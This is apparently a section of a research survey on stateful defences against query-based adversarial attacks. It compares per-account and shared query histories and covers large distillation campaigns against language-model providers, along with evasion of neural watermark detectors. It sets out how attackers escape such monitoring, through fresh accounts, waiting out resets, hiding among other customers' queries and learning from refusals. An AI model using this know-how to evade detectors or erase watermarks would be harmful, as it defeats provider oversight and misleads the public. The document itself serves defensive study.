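A stateful defence works only if the attacker's queries are kept in the same record and the service's response to an alarm stops the attack. Chen and colleagues keep a separate history for each account and close the account after an alarm. Blacklight, by Li and colleagues, keeps one store for the whole service and refuses individual queries. The line-search test of Tondi and colleagues can also examine a batch of queries from several users.

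### A quota for each account

An attacker can escape a per-account history by opening another account. Chen and colleagues' detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag one, so an attacker who abandons every account after 50 queries never triggers an alarm. The unmodified Boundary Attack takes 14,720 queries, so it would use up 295 accounts this way, only slightly more than the 288 that the service would close if the attacker ignored the detector. The best disguised attack, NES with an auto-encoder, would use up 268 accounts this way, but only 97 if the attacker kept each account until the service closed it.

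The defence therefore works like a quota of roughly 50 to 140 queries per account. Ninety-seven accounts cost $9.70 at ten cents each and $1,940 at $20 each.

An attacker with only one account has to wait instead. Suppose the service deletes each query after 100 hours, and the attacker somehow knows when the next alarm is due and pauses until the history is empty. The disguised attack would then need 97 pauses, or about 13 months in total.

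### One store for the whole service

Blacklight compares each query with queries from all customers, so changing accounts does not help an attacker. Li and colleagues criticise the earlier detector for clearing its history after each alarm, which lets most of an attack's queries pass. They tested both detectors on CIFAR-10 against attackers who kept going after every alarm, for up to 100,000 queries.

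| Attack | Queries detected, Chen and colleagues | Queries detected, Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded, Chen and colleagues | Attacks that succeeded, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using probabilities | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, using labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

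(ECO solves a discrete optimisation problem instead of estimating a gradient.)

The earlier detector has low detection rates mainly because it keeps a separate history for each account, and the empty history after each alarm represents the attacker's next account. These rates do not measure how well the encoder would work with a shared store. Li and colleagues attribute the resets to computing time, since the encoder's search time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries, whereas Blacklight searches 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds.

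The Boundary Attack failed against Blacklight even though almost a third of its queries went undetected, because the refusals fell on the queries that most resembled earlier ones, and the attacker needs those for fine adjustments. Sending a refused picture again does not help, because it still resembles the stored ones. Random refusals would only have made the attack about three times as long, and the median attack would have finished after about 6,700 queries, far below the limit of 100,000.

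Storage is a weak reason to prefer separate histories. A million uncompressed colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels take up about 150 gigabytes, and Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one new photograph with all of them. But Blacklight's fingerprints for a million queries take up only about 2 gigabytes, and Chen and colleagues' encodings would take up about half a gigabyte.

A service has to empty a shared store periodically, and a patient attacker can stop at each refusal and resume after the next reset. Li and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10. The fastest attack, HopSkipJump, needed 1,092 resets on average, while the label-only version of NES needed 65,837. With daily resets, HopSkipJump would take about three years and make only 1,125 queries, so the attacker would get roughly one useful answer per reset. If the service emptied the store every hour to save space, the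 attack would take about 46 days.

A shared store also causes false alarms when different customers submit versions of the same news photograph. An attacker could submit such a photograph to make the service refuse other customers' versions.

Chen and colleagues store encodings instead of customers' pictures, partly because keeping the pictures for longer than necessary is a privacy risk. Blacklight keeps only hashes that nobody can feasibly reverse, computed with a secret random number that changes at every reset. These hashes should reveal less than encodings, which are designed to place similar pictures close together. However, anyone who submits a photograph from a new account and receives a refusal learns that somebody has probably submitted a nearly identical one since the last reset.

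### Honest customers as cover

Tondi and colleagues' model of a mixed batch does not specify who sent each query, so the honest-looking queries can be an attacker's cover queries or come from other customers. The same error bounds apply in both cases, and an attacker gains nothing by splitting the aligned queries among accounts.

Other customers' queries hide the attacker's, so the attacker doesn't need to send decoys. This matters for the covariance tests because they can only handle batches of fewer than 3,072 CIFAR-10 images. If a service receives a million queries a day, a batch of 3,000 covers just over four minutes. An attacker who sends one query every five minutes would never have two in the same batch, and a HopSkipJump attack of 20,000 queries would take about 69 days. By contrast, Blacklight's store, if reset daily, would hold up to 288 of this attacker's queries at once.

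After an alarm on a pooled batch, a defender using the smallest-eigenvalue test could identify the account to close by checking how much weight each query has in the combination that produces the eigenvalue. If three queries lie on a line and the rest are unrelated, only those three should have large weights, and the service could look up who sent them. Tondi and colleagues use only the eigenvalue. The weights would become less reliable as the batch approached its maximum size.

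### What refusals and closed accounts reveal

Refusing a query does the least harm to a wrongly flagged customer. With one false alarm per 1,000 queries, a customer who sends 1,000 independent queries loses one answer on average, whereas closing accounts at the first alarm would give that customer a 63 per cent chance of losing the account. Li and colleagues chose refusal partly for this reason and partly because it works without identifying which accounts belong to the same attacker.

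An attacker also learns immediately from a refusal that the query was too similar to an earlier one. OARS uses this information to evade Blacklight, so the zero success rates in the table above apply only to attackers who do not learn from refusals.

Closing the account reveals less. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who opens an account, submits 51 pictures and sees whether the account survives. This gives a single bit of information about the secret encoder. The attacker can do better by submitting 50 pictures, then choosing each further picture so that it has a probability p of triggering the alarm, and noting which one does. The information gained from each account, in bits, is

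[−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / p

With p = 1/18, this gives 5.6 bits from about 68 queries: 50 to fill the history and, on average, 18 more. Chen and colleagues calculate that this value of p yields the most information per query. Refusals could reveal up to one bit per query, or 68 bits from as many queries, and the attacker would keep the account.

The service can hide the moment of the alarm by closing the account later. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries, or until the account's total reaches the next power of two. Under the second rule, an account that triggers an alarm at its 70th query stays open until its 128th. If no customer sends more than 2²⁰ queries, there are 21 possible closing times, so each closure reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. This rule also gives the attacker up to twice as many answers from each account, so the attacker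 may need only half as many accounts.

They also propose a milder schedule, with possible closing times about 10 per cent apart. With this schedule, the best disguised attack would still need about 88 accounts instead of 97. Each closure could reveal up to 6.7 bits, which is a ceiling for any account. The 5.6 bits revealed without any delay is what an attacker gets when trying to save queries, so comparing the two figures does not show that the milder schedule reduces the leak. For an honest customer, a delay only postpones the loss of the account and makes it harder to work out what caused it.

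### Wrong answers and a stricter detector

Random answers hide the alarm better, at least at first, as they did in the decision-tree experiment. But an attacker can test for them by submitting slightly altered copies of a picture with an obvious label. If there are ten classes and the service answers at random, three copies have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of all receiving the correct label.

A service could instead return carefully chosen false answers. Li and colleagues object that this takes much more computation and record-keeping, and that the service might accidentally give a real attacker a valid answer. False answers, carefully chosen or not, are also the most harmful response for an honest customer, who would notice a refusal but may act on a wrong label.

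If the service instead switches to a more complicated detection function, as Tondi and colleagues suggest, an attacker could notice the switch by checking whether boundary points found earlier still lie on the boundary.

A classifier's owner could similarly use an ordinary classifier for most accounts and one trained on adversarial examples for flagged accounts. With the two classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained, a wrongly flagged customer would keep the account but see almost twice as many mistakes. Switching classifiers would not be enough on its own, because the Boundary Attack nearly always succeeded against the second one too.

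Tondi and colleagues left the question of how to respond to an alarm to future work. They also suggested modelling the contest as a dynamic game, in which both sides learn from earlier moves, or as an inspection game. In an inspection game, the user decides whether to break the rules, and the inspector chooses a test with this decision in mind.

Suppose a successful attack is worth $100 to the attacker and an alarm costs the attacker $25. Attacking pays only if the probability of an alarm is below 80 per cent, the point at which the expected gain (0.2 × $100) equals the expected loss (0.8 × $25). If an alarm costs $400, attacking pays only below 20 per cent. A harsher response can therefore deter attackers even with a less sensitive detector. Such a detector would raise fewer false alarms, but each one would do more harm. The argument fails if the attacker can replace a lost account for a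 few cents.

### Twenty thousand accounts

Recent attacks on large language models have involved far more accounts than Chen and colleagues considered. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using answers from its language model, Claude, to train their own models, a form of model extraction known as distillation. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account.

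Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how commercial resellers spread such traffic across networks of accounts and third-party cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, a new one replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. The customers' requests served as cover queries, and the customers presumably paid for them, since the resellers sell access.

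A network of 20,000 accounts could send a million queries to Chen and colleagues' detector, 50 from each account, without raising an alarm. The unmodified NES attack needs only about 325,000. Chen and colleagues thought it would be impractical to study the encoder through closed accounts because that would take thousands of them. But a network this size has enough accounts to reveal about 112,000 bits, at 5.6 bits per closed account.

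Anthropic's reported methods suggest a compromise between separate histories and a shared one, in which the service groups accounts that seem to belong together. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic attributed the distillation campaigns by correlating IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and by using reports from industry partners. Anthropic's controls include tools that look for attack patterns in traffic and coordinated activity across accounts. It also introduced safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation, so it doesn't rely on bans alone (The Hacker News, 2026).

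Anthropic detected the campaign by one of the companies, MiniMax, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A service that closes every account at the first alarm would have less chance to observe how an attacker behaves.

OpenAI reported a similar case on 30 September 2026. Its report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the internal record a model produces while it works through a task. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July and says it identified and disrupted the campaign.

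These accounts come from the companies themselves and concern language models. They are evidence that large providers look for coordinated querying, but not that any provider protects an image classifier with a boundary count, a line-search test or a similarity test. Anthropic said that the prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, which are much broader signals than evidence of a search for a decision boundary.

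Even a store that covers all of a provider's accounts may miss part of a campaign. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes operators who spread their requests over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point. They switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and they check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures, so misleading answers would have to pass those checks. Someone searching for an adversarial example has less freedom to spread queries, because each provider's classifier has different boundaries, but could still reach the same classifier through several resellers.

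## Watermark detectors that are neural networks

Neural networks now read many of the watermarks on AI-generated images, so the detectors for these watermarks are also classifiers. An attacker who queries one is carrying out both an oracle attack and a query attack. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses to mark the images its AI models produce. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports Google's claim that it has marked more than 100 billion images and videos.

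### Training the encoder and the detector

The design needs two programs. The encoder E changes an image x slightly so that it carries a mark, and the detector g reports whether a mark is present. The designers train both as neural networks to minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(E(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, E(x)) ≤ ε

Here τ is a randomly chosen everyday alteration, such as cropping or compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the detector for missing a mark, and the second for reporting one in an unmarked image. The visible difference d between the original and the marked image must not exceed ε. The pattern is learned during training and can differ from image to image, whereas the designer of a correlation detector chooses it in advance.

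Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, argue that neural watermark detectors are vulnerable to adversarial examples, as neural networks generally are. The training images cover only part of the space of possible images, which leaves "blind spots" where a tiny change reverses the detector's decision.

They also object that these detectors have no secret key. *Broken Arrows* needed only its key to stay secret, so its program could be published, but anyone who obtains a neural detector can use it to erase the mark or copy it onto other images. A company that runs the detector on its own servers can keep the network's weights secret, but this secret is hard to replace. Gowal and colleagues point out that the detector must still recognise marked images already in circulation, so a company can easily update its detector but cannot correct a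 weakness in marks it has already embedded. They also mention private keys for generating the hidden message that a mark can carry, so not all of these systems lack a key.

### Two thousand queries

Gesny and Giboulot compared *Broken Arrows* with two neural schemes, VideoSeal and TrustMark, which normally hide messages of 256 and 100 bits. To obtain a yes-or-no answer, they compared the network's raw output r with a vector k that represents the expected message as plus and minus ones:

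cos θ = |rᵀk| / (‖r‖ ‖k‖)

The detector reports a watermark if the angle θ is below a set limit. With 256 bits, the angle between unrelated vectors is typically within about four degrees of a right angle. A limit of about 73 degrees flags only one unmarked image in a million.

The test used 200 photographs of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and all three watermarks changed a typical pixel by about two grey levels. An attacker who knew everything about the neural detectors could erase their marks with changes of about a quarter of a grey level. Erasing *Broken Arrows* from every image took changes of about 2.5 grey levels, even though the attacker had its secret key.

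A second attacker received only yes-or-no answers and could make 2,000 queries per image. To succeed on every image, it had to change the pixels more than five times as much for *Broken Arrows* as for the neural schemes. Gesny and Giboulot suspect that the geometry of neural detectors makes it easier to find a good starting point on the boundary.

The comparison did not include SynthID or test cropping and rotation, which modern schemes usually handle well. *Broken Arrows* was also less secure than VideoSeal in tests where the attacker had no access to the detector but could accept a badly distorted image.

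The black-box attack, called CGBA, would leave plenty of evidence in a query history. Each round took about ten queries to find a point on the boundary and two to estimate a direction, so a budget of 2,000 queries allows about 170 rounds. Roughly five-sixths of the queries go to boundary searches, a far larger share than in HopSkipJump. CGBA searches along a semicircle instead of a straight line, so a test for three aligned queries could miss it. But a semicircle lies in one plane, so any four of its points are linearly dependent, and the covariance matrix of the line-search test would still become nearly singular.

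### Two ideas from machine learning

In 2018 Quiring and colleagues transferred an attack and a defence from machine learning to watermarking. Both experiments used classical watermarks but are also relevant to neural ones.

An attack that used a neural substitute for the *Broken Arrows* detector removed the watermark from all 250 test images. A follow-up by Quiring and Rieck, *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, showed that the substitute doesn't need to be very accurate. Theirs correctly classified 87 per cent of the images in one test set and 75 per cent in another, yet the attack removed the watermark from all 225 images selected from each set.

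An attacker can use a public image generator to collect the marked and unmarked training images without querying the detector, because the generator marks everything it produces and the attacker's own photographs are unmarked. The substitute might then learn to recognise AI-generated pictures in general instead of the mark. To prevent this, the attacker could have the generator lightly edit ordinary photographs, since Google and OpenAI also mark edited images.

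The defence was an added one-class detector, which recognises plausible versions of a marked image. If an image differed from known harmless versions by more than a set limit, the detector answered at random. Without the defence, all 50 Blind Newton attacks succeeded. At limits of 0.31 and 0.46, three of the 50 succeeded. At 0.18 and 0.23, none succeeded, and the detector accepted every harmless version. At 0.02, it rejected 4.47 per cent of the harmless versions.

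This defence keeps no history, so it is not stateful. It would also be hard to use in a public detector, because it measures the distance to altered copies of one particular marked image. If someone submitted an unrelated photograph, the detector would treat it as implausible and answer at random. A public service would need a model of plausible images in general, which is much harder to build.

### Who may query the detectors

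When Gowal and colleagues published their paper in October 2025, only trusted testers could use Google's verification service. Google opened image verification to users of its Gemini app on 20 November (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* now lists Search and Chrome as well.

OpenAI adopted SynthID for its own images in May 2026. It also introduced a public verification page (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026) and added API access in July. The table shows who may use each detector, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* and OpenAI's help pages.

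| Detector | Who may query it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini app | signed-in users | images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's verification page | the public | images, audio, PDFs |
| OpenAI's API | developers and organisations with access | images, audio, PDFs |
| OpenAI's text detector | organisations with a qualifying purpose, such as research | text |

The API gives an attacker the yes-or-no answer that a query attack requires. According to OpenAI's *Content Provenance Checks*, the result is either "detected" or "not_detected". For images, the API reports the watermark separately from C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin, so an attacker can tell whether each signal is still present.

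OpenAI says that a positive result means, with rare errors, that the image came from its tools, while a negative result leaves the image's origin open. A forged watermark on a genuine photograph could therefore mislead people more than a missing watermark on an AI-generated picture. Although the forger's search starts on the unmarked side, it also ends at the decision boundary, so a stateful defence could look for the same traces.

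Rate limits are the main published restriction on repeated queries. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries per second, and OpenAI's API returns an error when a customer exceeds their limit. OpenAI's *Content Provenance API* offers higher limits for newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators.

Limiting queries per second does little to stop an efficient attack. At one query a second, the 2,000 queries in Gesny and Giboulot's test would take 33 minutes. Under the early BOWS-2 limit of 30 queries a day, they would take 67 days, but an honest newsroom might need more than 30 checks in a morning.

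Gowal and colleagues say they aim to make black-box attacks computationally infeasible at scale, and they rely mainly on robust training. They describe no defence that compares a query with earlier ones. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have publicly described such monitoring elsewhere, although either could be using it without saying so.

European law may limit how far companies can restrict access. Gesny and Giboulot count the EU AI Act among the rules that require AI-generated content to be easily identifiable and traceable, but this does not necessarily mean that everyone must be able to query a detector. OpenAI restricts its text detector to qualifying organisations and says that its arrangements for text are consistent with its obligations under the Act. This suggests that OpenAI does not think the Act requires a fully public text detector, but the question remains open for images.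 If companies must keep their detectors public, they cannot stop query attacks by restricting access, and stateful defences become more important.

### Testing a stateful defence

No published experiment appears to have tested a stateful defence on a neural watermark detector. The tests by Gesny and Giboulot would be a good starting point, because VideoSeal and TrustMark are publicly available and the attack already works against them. An experimenter could repeat these attacks, add attempts at forgery, and run several metadetectors on the recorded queries. Repeating the experiment on *Broken Arrows* would show whether the same metadetectors work better on a classical watermark.

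Counting queries that fall near the decision boundary may work better for these detectors than for ordinary classifiers. After everyday alterations of random strength, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners recognised 99.98 per cent of marked images and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of unmarked ones in its hardest tests. These error rates are far below that of Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, so images from honest users should fall near the boundary less often, although a detector can classify an image correctly even when it is close to the boundary.

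For the 256-bit detector, suppose the margin runs from 68 to 78 degrees, five degrees on either side of the limit. If the outputs for unmarked images point in random directions, as Gesny and Giboulot assume in their method, about one unmarked image in 1,250 falls in the margin. An alarm that goes off when at least three of 100 queries fall in the margin would then flag fewer than one in 10,000 batches of independent, unmarked images. The experimenter would have to measure the rate for marked images, since it depends on how people edit them.

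Gowal and colleagues distrust such assumptions about a network's output. They instead compare each image's score with the scores of n calibration images, and calculate

p = (1 + number of unmarked calibration images with at least as high a score) / (n + 1)

With n calibration images, the smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-positive rate of one in a million requires about a million images. The detector also uses a similar value for marked images and can abstain when the evidence is unclear. A metadetector could count these abstentions as hits, so the designer would not have to choose a separate margin.

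Li and colleagues' Blacklight would be a suitable similarity test, because it works on large images without a trained encoder. Altered copies of popular pictures would again cause false alarms, and a public verification tool is likely to receive many of them, because people use it to check pictures spreading online. Gowal and colleagues also expect platforms to run detectors on most content shared on the web. A boundary count would ignore altered copies as long as the watermark remained clearly readable. A test that combined both methods could raise an alarm only for groups of similar queries that also lie close to the boundary.

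The experiment's honest traffic should therefore include many altered copies of popular pictures, large batches from newsrooms and successive video frames, all with and without watermarks. If none of 3,000 simulated honest accounts triggered an alarm, the true false-alarm rate for such accounts would probably be below 0.1 per cent.

For the attacks, the experimenter should record whether the defence raises an alarm and how distorted the attacker's best image is at that point. CGBA starts with a heavily altered image and gradually improves it, so an alarm after 20 queries might leave the attacker with a visibly damaged image, while one after 1,500 might come too late. The attackers should also try cover queries, several accounts and methods such as OARS that learn from refusals. The experimenter should include an attack prepared on a substitute model as a control, because it would leave little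 or no trace in the query history.
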